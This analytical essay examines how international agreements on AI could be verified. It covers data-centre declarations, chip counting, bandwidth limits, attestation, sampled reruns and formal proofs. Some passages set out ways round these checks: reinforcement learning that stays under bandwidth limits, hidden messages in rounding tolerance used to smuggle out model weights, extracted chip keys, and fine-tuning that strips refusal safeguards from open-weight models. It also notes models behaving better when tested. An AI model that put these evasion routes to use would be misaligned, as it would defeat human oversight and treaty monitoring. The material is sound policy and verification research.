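Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 military technologies, which made 29 cases because some changed category over time. Five cases were in the dead zone, and the only agreement among those five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection regime.

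Anti-satellite weapons illustrate the dead zone. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In the 1978–79 anti-satellite talks, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked that the ban cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States insisted that it would not use the Shuttle that way, but struggled to prove it. Inspections might have helped, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that they could reveal too much about other American space systems.

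Vaynman and Volpe expect the same outcome for AI. They predict that military and civilian systems will look alike, with any difference hidden in the code, and that armies and companies will use AI for so many purposes that governments will refuse to let inspectors examine it. They conclude that controls on military AI face insurmountable obstacles, and suggest regulating how states behave instead of what they possess. They admit that other states could then respond only after the damage is done.

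This prediction goes beyond their evidence. Their study covers weapons and the platforms that carry them. It excludes components, production methods and technologies that only improve other weapons, and they put AI in this last group. They note that no international agreement has limited the excluded technologies, but also that states had little to gain from limiting most of them. That would no longer be true of advanced AI if governments came to see it as a serious danger to themselves.

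The theory also concerns the line between military and civilian uses, but several of the hardest problems involve telling one military use from another. The launchers in Romania were openly military, and Russia wanted to know whether they were for interceptors or cruise missiles. A treaty on autonomous weapons would raise a similar question about drones that are all openly military.

AI may also be too broad a category to judge as a whole. Lamberth and Scharre agree that a ban on all military AI is unrealistic, but they think states could limit particular uses, as they once limited poison gas without trying to ban chemistry. Daley points out that the largest computing clusters are industrial installations that need a lot of power and cooling, which makes them much easier to find than a program on a drone.

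Finally, a technology can become easier to distinguish. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads, so American intelligence could readily tell them apart. Engineers and generals had made those choices for reasons unrelated to a treaty. Verification zones would require designers to deliberately create a similar separation, and an owner can rewrite a checkpoint far more quickly than move a missile out of a silo.

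## Chips and data centres as declared, inspectable designs

Large data centres are the part of AI that most resembles a nuclear plant, and the most promising place to try declared-design verification. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, running for months in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. By contrast, a drone's owner can hide the program that controls its weapon almost anywhere on board.

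Baker (2023) made this comparison in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and was cautiously optimistic. Baker argued that the foreseeable problems of checking large-scale training would be no worse than those nuclear verification had already overcome, provided that governments prepared affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets and a modest inspection system that they could expand quickly. Baker roughly estimated that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear non-proliferation inspections, or less. Disclosing the sites might be tolerable, since Washington and Moscow had told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

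### A questionnaire for a data centre

In Baker's hypothetical agreement, states report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and keep data-centre chips at declared sites. Most of a fuller declaration would have a counterpart in the IAEA's questionnaire for enrichment plants:

| Data centre declaration | Counterpart for an enrichment plant | How others could confirm it |
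|---|---|---|
| Address, owner, building plans | Questions 1–12, general | Satellites for the exterior, inspectors for the rooms |
| Power and cooling | Questions 13–16, maximum power use | Satellites roughly, electricity meters much better |
| Number, type and identifiers of chips | Questions 13–16, capacity | Inspectors, by counting and sampling |
| Network layout | Questions 13–16, flow diagrams | Inspectors, by tracing cables |
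| Log of computing jobs | Questions 25–28, accounting | Monitoring devices, or rerunning some of the jobs |
| Purpose | Questions 1–12, purpose | Only indirectly, from the other answers |
| Plans for retired chips | Questions 29–30, closure | Inspectors, by watching the chips' destruction |

Chips are more like centrifuges than like uranium, because operators don't use them up. The closest thing to nuclear material is computing time. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose "compute accounting", in which the owner has to explain what all its chips were doing. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs used 6 million, the remaining 1.2 million could keep about 1,700 chips busy all month. Chips may have been idle for those hours, which a power meter could help confirm.

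Inspectors could check for missing chips by choosing identifiers at random from the declared list and asking the operator to produce those chips. If 1% of the chips at a large site are missing, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Sampling from the list can't reveal undeclared chips, however. To find those, Baker suggests counting the chips in server rooms and using design information verification to look for secret rooms. Inspectors would also watch the exits in case staff moved chips around the building ahead of them.

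### What satellites can show at Horinger

Outsiders can learn a good deal about a site without a declaration. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, assesses Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, using satellite images, company disclosures and a model of how much power the cooling equipment can support.

The images show land clearing in October 2023 and a first working building in June 2025. In March 2026 another building had cooling towers, but no vapour was visible above them and a crane still stood over the roof, so the analysts judged that it was not yet fully operational. By 12 May cars were parked in front, and some of the cooling fans showed coloured blurs. Many satellite cameras record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan appears as a coloured blur.

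By August 2026 three buildings were running at Huawei's Horinger data centre. Epoch AI estimated that they had 170 MW of power for computing equipment and computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts this at roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

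The power estimate comes largely from equipment that anyone can photograph, but the computing estimate also depends on which chips are inside. Epoch AI thinks they are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. By its figures, the site uses about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, whereas a site full of H100s needs about 1 kW each. An analyst who wrongly assumed Nvidia chips would therefore overestimate Horinger's computing capacity by a factor of about two. Declaring the chip types would remove much of this uncertainty, and the power estimate would help to test the declaration.

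The site's purpose is harder to establish. Cottier and Bye cite Huawei documents indicating that Horinger has servers designed mainly for training and running large models. Enforcing a rule against large training runs would require distinguishing training models from running them.

### Fast links as a functional difference

The speed of the links between groups of chips is the best candidate for a functionally related difference. It affects how well chips can train a large model together, and an inspector can check it without seeing the model.

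An AI model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training, and a program that runs them. To train a large model, developers commonly put copies of it on many groups of chips, or pods. Each pod processes different text and calculates how every weight should change. The pods then average their results before starting the next batch, so every few seconds each one sends and receives about as much data as the whole model contains. Inference, which means running a finished model, can take place within a single pod that receives only the user's text and sends out only the answer.

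*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares the data rates needed for training and inference with Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, on pods of 128 H100s. In training, each exchange between pods is about 810 GB at two bytes per weight. A batch took 6.2 seconds, so each pod needs about 131 GB per second in each direction. For inference, a pod can read about 40,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 KB per second, about 1.5 million times less than training needs.

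| Traffic for one 128-chip pod | Data per second, each way |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB |
| Training with methods that economise on communication | 13.1 MB |
| Suggested limit | 125 KB |
| Reading text for inference | 85 KB |

The suggested bandwidth limit is 1 megabit per second. Scher and Thiergart describe a switch with one very slow setting and one fast one, which inspectors could check in person and with cameras. Each pod might also need a metal cage to block radio signals, because a hidden link as fast as a 5G phone connection could be enough for distributed training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists limits on bandwidth and delay among the ways to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training.

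The weakness is that a technician could undo the limit in minutes by flipping a switch or plugging in a cable, so the cameras would have to run all the time. If a government expelled the inspectors, it could reconnect its pods almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart's design draws on an earlier proposal for manufacturers to build chips in fixed sets. Fixed sets would be harder to undo, much as a narrow missile tube is harder to widen than a bolted cover is to remove, but the approach would only work for new chips.

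The limit also restricts some legitimate uses. A pod could handle plenty of text at 1 megabit per second, but barely one ordinary video stream.

### Training that needs less communication

Distributed training methods are designed to work over slow links. In one method, each pod trains alone for many steps before sharing its results. Scher and Thiergart cite an experiment in which a small model performed about as well as usual with 500 steps between exchanges. A larger model performed somewhat worse than usual with 125 steps. Another method compressed the data 117-fold without harming performance, though the researchers tested it on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

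Scher and Thiergart assumed that developers could combine a 100-fold saving from each method. A pod would then exchange 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB per second, as shown in the table. Under the suggested limit, that exchange would take 18 hours, so training would take about 100 times as long.

Another 100-fold saving would remove that margin. If pods could train usefully for 10,000 steps between exchanges, they would spend about 17 hours computing for every 18 hours of communication, and could largely do both at once. The cited experiments are far from this, and their models were hundreds of times smaller than Llama. But they date from 2024 or earlier, and inspectors would have to lower the limit as methods improved. They could not lower it much, because it is already only about 1.5 times what inference needs.

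Developers could also split one model across pods, with each pod holding a few layers, but this works badly under the limit. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the split model could process only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression, compared with about 2.6 million in Llama's original training.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and developers adjust the weights to favour the successful ones. Most of the computing may go into the attempts, which are inference. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that if this kind of work came to dominate training, bandwidth limits might not slow it much.

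Suppose one pod updates the weights while 99 others, all under the limit, generate attempts. The text of those attempts fits easily through the slow links. The 99 pods also need fresh copies of the model, and sending one 810 GB copy at the limited speed would take 75 days. But honest operators have to load models too, so Scher and Thiergart would allow fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. The 99 pods could then always work with a copy about two days old. If the developers trained only a small add-on of 1 GB, sending it over the slow links would take just over two hours.

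Working with an outdated copy would probably make learning less efficient, but nowhere near 100 times slower. From outside, the 99 pods would appear to be serving customers. Bandwidth limits are therefore fairly good evidence against one large conventional training run, but poor evidence against reinforcement learning. To check for reinforcement learning, inspectors would need to know where the generated text goes and which chips update the weights.

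### Location checks, sealed boxes and guarantees

A chip could help to prove its location. Servers in known places send it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within roughly 1,000 km of the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal faster. The method identifies only the chip's region, not its building, which also makes it less intrusive. It fails if someone extracts the key and signs replies from another computer, so Scher and Thiergart think it probably needs more secure chips.

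Tamper protection is meant to keep such keys safe. An IAEA seal only has to show that somebody opened a door, but a sealed server has to resist tampering through months of unsupervised access by its owner, while power and data go in and heat comes out. Some designs would destroy the chip if they detected an intrusion, which protects the keys but could make a false alarm very expensive.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, combine these ideas. A secure processor sits next to the AI chip in a protected enclosure. It can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, or restrict which other chips the AI chip communicates with. The guarantees are flexible because the parties can change the rules later, but whoever controls the rules might be able to shut down another country's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any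 enforcement action.

Much of this equipment does not yet exist in a form that rival governments could rely on:

| Measure | What is available | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Existing methods | Permission to enter |
| Security features on chips | Some versions are commonplace | Protection against a state that owns the chip |
| Location replies | A worked-out method | Keys that a state cannot extract |
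| Sealed server enclosures | Proposals | A suitable design that someone has manufactured |
| Devices that record network traffic | Designs, and perhaps adaptable products | Vetted devices and a way to analyse the data |
| FlexHEGs | Proposals | A device that has withstood serious attack |

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of a FlexHEG in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed tamper-proof enclosures and suitable network devices among open problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the mechanisms best suited to treaty verification need more research or remain speculative, and that those already deployable are of limited use for a treaty.

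Baker's 2023 study concentrated on mechanisms built into chips, but the 2025 follow-up describes six largely independent layers of verification, including network recorders and power sensors that inspectors could attach to existing chips. Three of the layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. These need the least preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government with a few loyal staff.

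*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checks, without either side having to trust the other's processors. In the reinforcement learning example, this might detect text being sent to a training site elsewhere. If the pod that updates the weights is in the same building, the text never leaves it, so inspectors would also need recorders between the pods.

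### Chips that nobody declares

All these devices monitor chips whose location the inspectors already know. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of chip designer Nvidia, told a US Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang said the computers were going to China but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. The quoted statement shows that some chips get past export controls, but not how many.

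*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how many chips might be missing from a global declaration. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as powerful as H100s, they would equal about 12 Horingers. Many probably belong to ordinary smaller companies, and there is no reason to think they are all in one place.

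Satellite images can reveal only large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 MW and usually has cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all the smaller ones. Electricity records have a similar size limit, and even a large user with a steady load may be a cryptocurrency mine.

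These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could be as large as Horinger. They caution that the 10 MW figure is based on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

In a 2023 study, Baker was more confident, counting at least five layers of defence against undeclared chips, from instruments in chip factories to surprise inspections of data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten instead expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model falls. The 2025 draft treaty would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, but satellites can reliably find only clusters more than 600 times that size.

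Tracking chips from the factory is more promising, because few companies can make the most advanced ones. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of them, and three firms make the special memory they need. Inspectors could measure production, watch the gates and use design information verification to look for secret rooms in the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that such tracking could work today for new chips. But it would have to include the factories that supply Huawei, and it would do nothing about chips that had already disappeared.

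A chip can also be where its owner declared it and still be used by someone else. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers remotely use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A location check would not detect this, so the declaration would have to name the chip's users as well as its owner.

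### The maker and the next generation

A chip's security features convince only people who trust its maker. China would hardly accept an Nvidia chip's report as proof that the United States was complying, and Washington would have the same doubts about Huawei's chips at Horinger. One remedy is to scan a chip and compare its circuits with the published design, but Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They see more immediate promise in separate devices that both sides have examined. These devices could be much simpler than an AI chip and would also work with older chips that have weak security or none.

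Hardware also changes much faster than a nuclear plant. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger's computing capacity doubled between 12 May and 18 August 2026, when one more building came into use. An annual design check could easily have missed this for months. Epoch AI expects another building to open in December 2026. A further building due in early 2028 will use a newer Huawei chip, so inspectors would have to update their power estimates and perhaps their monitoring devices.

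Rapid chip turnover can help new security features spread, and it gradually makes a hidden stockpile outdated. But better training methods let developers do more with old chips, so governments can't count on a stockpile becoming harmless.

The rules would also need updating. Baker found that the IAEA could adopt new inspection technology by majority vote, whereas wider inspection rights needed ratification by each state, which took years longer and never happened in every country. An AI agreement would do better to put its chip list, bandwidth limits and declaration form in a technical annex that the parties can change without ratifying a new treaty.

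## Proving which software and model a computer is running

An inspector can count a data centre's chips and trace its cables without learning which programs the chips are running. The closest software equivalent to comparing a nuclear plant with its drawings starts with the developer committing to a digital fingerprint of the approved program and model weights. The chip then measures what it loads and signs a report, which the verifier compares with the fingerprint. Verifiers can also rerun a sample of the work on trusted hardware to see whether the results match, a method called recomputation.

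### The fingerprint of a model

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash. In a toy version, start at zero and go through the weights in order. For each one, multiply the running number by 37, add the weight and keep only the last three digits. Here are the results for a tiny model with the weights 3, 8, 5 and 2, and for a copy in which the third weight is 6:

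| Step | Original model | Third weight changed to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0 × 37 + 3 = 3 | 0 × 37 + 3 = 3 |
| Second weight | 3 × 37 + 8 = 119 | 3 × 37 + 8 = 119 |
| Third weight | 119 × 37 + 5 = 4408, keep 408 | 119 × 37 + 6 = 4409, keep 409 |
| Fourth weight | 408 × 37 + 2 = 15098, keep **098** | 409 × 37 + 2 = 15135, keep **135** |

Changing one weight changes the hash from 098 to 135. But such a change is easy to hide with this toy function. Someone who also changed the last weight from 2 to 965 would get 098 again.

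Real hash functions scramble the data far more thoroughly. SHA-256, a common standard, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and no two different files with the same result are publicly known. The SHA-256 hash of a file containing only the character 1 begins 6b86b273. If the character is 2, the hash begins d4735e3a.

A developer can publish a model's hash without revealing the weights, because nobody can work backwards from the hash to such a large and unpredictable file. The hash is then a commitment, because if the developer later shows inspectors a different model, its hash won't match. If a file is short, an outsider could hash all its likely contents and see which hash matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the file before hashing it.

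This comparison is more exact than anything inspectors could do with bombers. The US Air Force had to convert each B-52 separately, so seeing one converted aircraft did not prove much about the next. Copies of a model are identical bit for bit, so one hash covers them all. However, a hash shows only whether two files differ, not whether the difference matters. Fixing a typing error in a program changes its hash as completely as rewriting it. Companies also often store weights at lower precision to save memory (quantization), and each such version has its own hash, so a developer would have to declare every version it uses.

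### A signed report from the chip

Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but not which file a computer is running. Attestation is meant to show this. It is a signed statement by a chip reporting which software or model it has loaded. Nvidia's data-centre chips already offer a form of it as part of "confidential computing", a feature that also encrypts customers' data so that the company running the machines can't read it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how it works:

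1. Each chip has a built-in secret and a certificate, signed by Nvidia, that identifies it as genuine.
2. The chip combines the secret with measurements of its firmware, the basic software that controls it, to produce a signing key.
3. The verifier checks the certificates, makes sure that Nvidia has not revoked them, and requests a report.
4. The chip signs a report with 64 records, which contain hashes of its firmware, settings and other components.
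5. The verifier checks the signature and compares each hash with a list of allowed values.

These records describe the state of the chip, not the AI model it runs. A similar Intel feature for the server's main processor measures the software loaded at launch. To cover the model too, that software could include a small loader that hashes the weights file and adds the hash to a signed report. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested a related arrangement, in which an extra layer of software measures an individual application. Attestation took about 1.2 seconds in total, and the extra layer added about 1% of that time. However, the checking software could not verify every measurement from Nvidia's H200 chip.

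Measuring a whole AI workload is harder than measuring one application. Baker and colleagues list it as an open problem because an owner may try to hide what the code does and where the model and data are stored in memory.

The slowdown from running in this protected mode is fairly small. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same eight-chip server with the protection on and off. With good settings, the protection slowed inference by about 1–3% and training by 10–13%. Training slows more because its chips exchange more data, all of which the server has to encrypt. With poor settings, standard inference software lost 30–40% of its speed. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the protection was secure. They did not test traffic between servers, which large training runs depend on.

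Since a report takes about a second, a verifier could request one every few minutes, with a new random number each time so that the operator could not reuse an old report. By comparison, New START allowed only 18 inspections a year. If a government cut off attestation, the verifier would notice within minutes. Daley argues that checks on AI training need to be continuous, or at least take place during the run, because a regime that detects a banned run only after the developer has copied the finished model gives no warning.

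Frequent reports are useful only if they are up to date. If the chip measures its software only at launch, a second report an hour later repeats the first measurement. The approved software must therefore either block changes to the program and weights during the run or measure them again.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

Recomputation works without a signature from the operator's chips. The operator logs every job, including the input, output, model and settings, and promptly gives the verifier a hash of each record. Later the verifier picks some records at random. The operator has to produce their full data, and a trusted computer repeats the calculations. The verifier must receive the hashes before the operator learns which records were picked, because an operator who knew the sample in advance could make sure that those records were accurate.

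Suppose a fraction *f* of the records are false. Each record the verifier picks has a probability of 1 − *f* of being true, so the probability that *n* records are all true is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore:

**1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ**

| Share of records that are false | 300 checked | 3,200 checked | 32,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
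| 0.1% | 26% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 27% | 96% |

The formula doesn't include the size of the log, which makes hardly any difference as long as the log is much larger than the sample. A busy data centre can therefore be checked with relatively little extra computing. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, gives the example of OpenRouter, a service that handles about 2 trillion tokens a day for many AI models. Rerunning 3,200 requests of average length would take about a hundred-thousandth of the computing used for that day's traffic. By Cankaya's figures, roughly 30 ordinary server processors could do this, even while imitating the arithmetic of AI chips. Much longer requests and a tenfold larger sample could raise the number of processors to nearly 3,000.

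OpenRouter handles about 330 million requests a day. If the records for 0.01% of them (33,000 requests) were false, a daily sample of 3,200 would have a 27% chance of catching at least one false record in a day and a 96% chance over ten days.

Recomputation is much weaker against rare violations. If only ten of 330 million requests are false, the verifier will almost certainly miss them. Recomputation is better suited to rules on large-scale use, where a violation makes up a noticeable share of the work. It also needs to be combined with compute accounting, because the verifier can't sample records the operator never logged.

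### Rounding errors

Repeating a calculation on an AI chip often gives a slightly different answer, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds down to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. AI chips do a vast number of additions, and the order can change with the type of chip, the software or the number of requests in a batch.

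These tiny differences can change the text a model produces. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers. A verifier who demanded an exact match would accuse many honest operators.

Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by measuring how far an output departs from a trusted rerun. Models normally choose tokens partly at random, so the operator and the verifier first agree on the random numbers. The two runs then chose the same token over 98% of the time. When a token differs, rounding is the likely cause if the token came a close second in the rerun, but something else is probably wrong if it came far behind. With 300 tokens of output, the method could distinguish a model stored at 4-bit precision from the original almost perfectly. It had more trouble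 detecting a small change to the setting that controls randomness, which for one model was hard to tell apart from the normal differences between two types of chip.

Any tolerance for rounding could let an operator hide a message by choosing between two acceptable tokens. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts the remaining capacity for hidden messages at about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, the operator of a 200,000-chip cluster could use this capacity to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

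Cankaya found that standard inference software, run without special settings, gave results identical to the last bit whenever the chip type, weights, software versions, batch size and division of work between chips were the same. The exceptions were some compressed models, for which the chip added numbers in whatever order they arrived. The operator therefore has to record only a little more information, and the verifier can replace a statistical judgement with a pass-or-fail test.

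The verifier does not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how several Nvidia chips round. In one test on part of a small model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program does not yet cover the mixture-of-experts design that most leading models use, though repeated runs of several such models on real chips gave matching results.

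Rounding errors can also help the verifier detect undeclared requests. If an operator adds such requests to a batch, the larger batch may change the rounding of the declared ones. This doesn't always work, because some batch sizes give identical results, especially with long prompts.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the rerun by proving mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing private data such as the weights. At present, this is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 23 days of preparatory calculation and 18 days of proving. *EigenAI* (2026) still puts the time to prove a single pass through a full model at minutes to hours. Its own system uses exact reruns instead, and only when someone disputes a result. That suits customers, who can see their own answers, but a treaty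 partner would have no answers to dispute and would have to check a sample of the calculations.

### Checking a training run

For training, the developer could save the weights at regular intervals and commit to a hash of each saved copy. The verifier would pick an interval, start from the earlier copy, repeat the training with the declared data and code, and check whether the result matches the later copy. Any undeclared training in that interval should produce different weights.

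There is less evidence that reruns can verify training than that they can verify inference. *Hawkeye* (2026) warns that when a training run is repeated, small differences can accumulate and lead to different final weights. Cankaya's experiments covered only inference. Some training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, but Cankaya notes that leading developers already prefer alternatives because they make training more stable. Another unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues, is how to detect data and code that a developer has designed to pass a partial rerun.

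Sampling also saves less computing. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 intervals and falsifies ten of them, or 1%. To have about a 95% chance of catching at least one, the verifier must repeat about 260 intervals, which takes roughly a quarter of the computing used in the original run. The formula above would give nearly 300, which is more than such a short log requires. Shorter intervals would reduce the computing needed, but the developer would have to store many more copies of the model.

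### Cankaya's proposal for the edge of the data centre

Both methods need a record that the operator cannot alter later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* (Cankaya et al.) proposes a traffic recorder that would create one by hashing everything that enters or leaves a data centre.

A processor that the verifier trusts would hash the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light without any electronics, would give the operator a copy of this transmission. The operator could use its own processors to confirm that the hashes were correct and that no secrets were sent with them.

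The device would also make it harder to hide messages in the traffic. It would overwrite spare fields in each data packet with random numbers and release the packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carried little information. Because either side might misuse the random numbers, each would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two.

Later, the verifier could choose a hash and challenge the operator to produce the data behind it. The data would go to a secure facility, where computers would repeat the work and check it against the rules without showing the contents to the verifier. The operator would have to store all the hashed traffic for as long as the agreement required.

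This resembles the IAEA's checks at the feed and withdrawal points of centrifuge plants, and it has a similar gap. An operator could still do undeclared work inside the building, but the device would make it hard to get the results out. That depends on the device covering every connection, so inspectors would also have to guard against hidden cables and radio links. Taps between the chips could reveal more of the work itself, and the team plans to describe those separately.

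Nobody has yet shown that the complete system works. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small group of engineers for a few months, and wants security specialists to try to defeat it.

### Programs with mathematical proofs

With some software, inspectors can identify a program and also be certain that it has a particular property. A formal proof shows that the program meets a precise requirement for every input the requirement covers, and another program checks each step of the proof. Inspectors could not do this for a bomber, because examining its wiring cannot rule out every way of arming a weapon.

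Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's AI model, Claude, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. Claude started with existing tests that feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned these tests into formal requirements, then proved that the libraries met them.

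EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs finish normally on every input under 64 MB, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of their own internal checks. The proofs apply to the parts of a library that the tests use, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They do not show that a library gives the right answers.

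OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed. In a separate part of the project, it proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression program, follows its published specification. This is a stronger result than proving that the program doesn't crash, because it shows that the program does what its specification says it should.

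Many data-centre servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V ones. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. Like Anthropic's proofs, it applies to the compiled program that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

For an AI agreement, the best candidates for formal proof are the small programs that do the checking, such as those that hash a model's weights or filter a drone's commands. Inspectors could identify the proved version of a program by its hash and use attestation to confirm that a computer had loaded it. The developer would need a new proof and a new hash after each update to the program, but AI has made such proofs much easier to produce.

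Someone still has to choose the right requirement. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a proof covers only its own model of the system and its specification, and argues that writing these has become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. If a loading program is required only not to crash, a version that loads the wrong weights could pass. Nobody knows how to write a full specification of good behaviour for an AI model, so confirming which model is running does not establish how it will behave.

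### Keys, chip makers and missing machines

Attestation, like the location checks, fails if someone extracts a chip's secret key. Someone who controls the manufacturer's signing key could do more damage, by certifying chips that do not exist. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone discovers the theft.

The verifier also has to trust the company that designed the chip and the factory that made it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* cites a 2026 survey of ways to check chips for hidden changes, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. An update can't remove a hidden change once the chip is in use. Recomputation avoids relying on the operator's chips, but both sides still need a secure place to do it. Baker and colleagues therefore say that small computing clusters that both governments can physically guard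 still need to be built.

These methods cannot detect hidden chips. A government could train a prohibited model in an undeclared building while every declared machine sent correct reports.

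## Why a verified model can still behave differently

New START inspectors who found a B-52's nuclear switch and cables missing could be fairly sure that the aircraft couldn't deliver nuclear weapons until someone reinstalled them. A verifier learns much less about what an AI model will do by matching it with its declared fingerprint. The owner can retrain a copy within hours, or give the same model new instructions and tools. Even if the owner changes nothing, nobody can work out from a model's weights everything it might do. Testing helps less if the model behaves better in situations that look like tests.

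### Retraining within hours

Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. Further training can weaken that safeguard without any activity visible to a satellite or a visiting inspector. Most of the evidence for this comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build a safeguard that would survive such training. Their longest attack on it ran for 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $136 if a chip rents for $4 an hour. Testers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. At the same pace, 500 steps would take about 50 minutes and cost around $7, whereas restoring a B-52 would cost roughly $150,000 by the Air Force estimate that Albon reported.

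The comparison is rough because the model had only 6.9 billion weights and the $7 leaves out the cost of collecting data and testing the result. But even for a model 100 times larger, the chip time would probably cost less than $1,000, and the developer could then copy the altered model for almost nothing.

Several groups have designed safeguards to withstand further training. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six of them to four open-weight models and trained each combination on harmful examples at three settings, for 72 runs of 3,375 steps each. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 (no use to the person asking) to 1. In every run the score was higher at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. At the most aggressive setting, the safeguards made almost no difference to the final score of Meta's Llama 3.1, which was between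 0.515 and 0.527 for the six protected versions and 0.528 for the unprotected one.

One safeguard did hold on one model, where the score never rose above 0.069. However, that protected model started at 0.425 on a test of general ability, compared with 0.664 for the original, and longer training might still have broken the safeguard. In some other runs the model became more harmful but also less capable, which would make it less useful to an attacker. Zloczower and colleagues attribute the general weakness to timing, because the defender must choose a safeguard before release and the attacker can decide afterwards how long to train.

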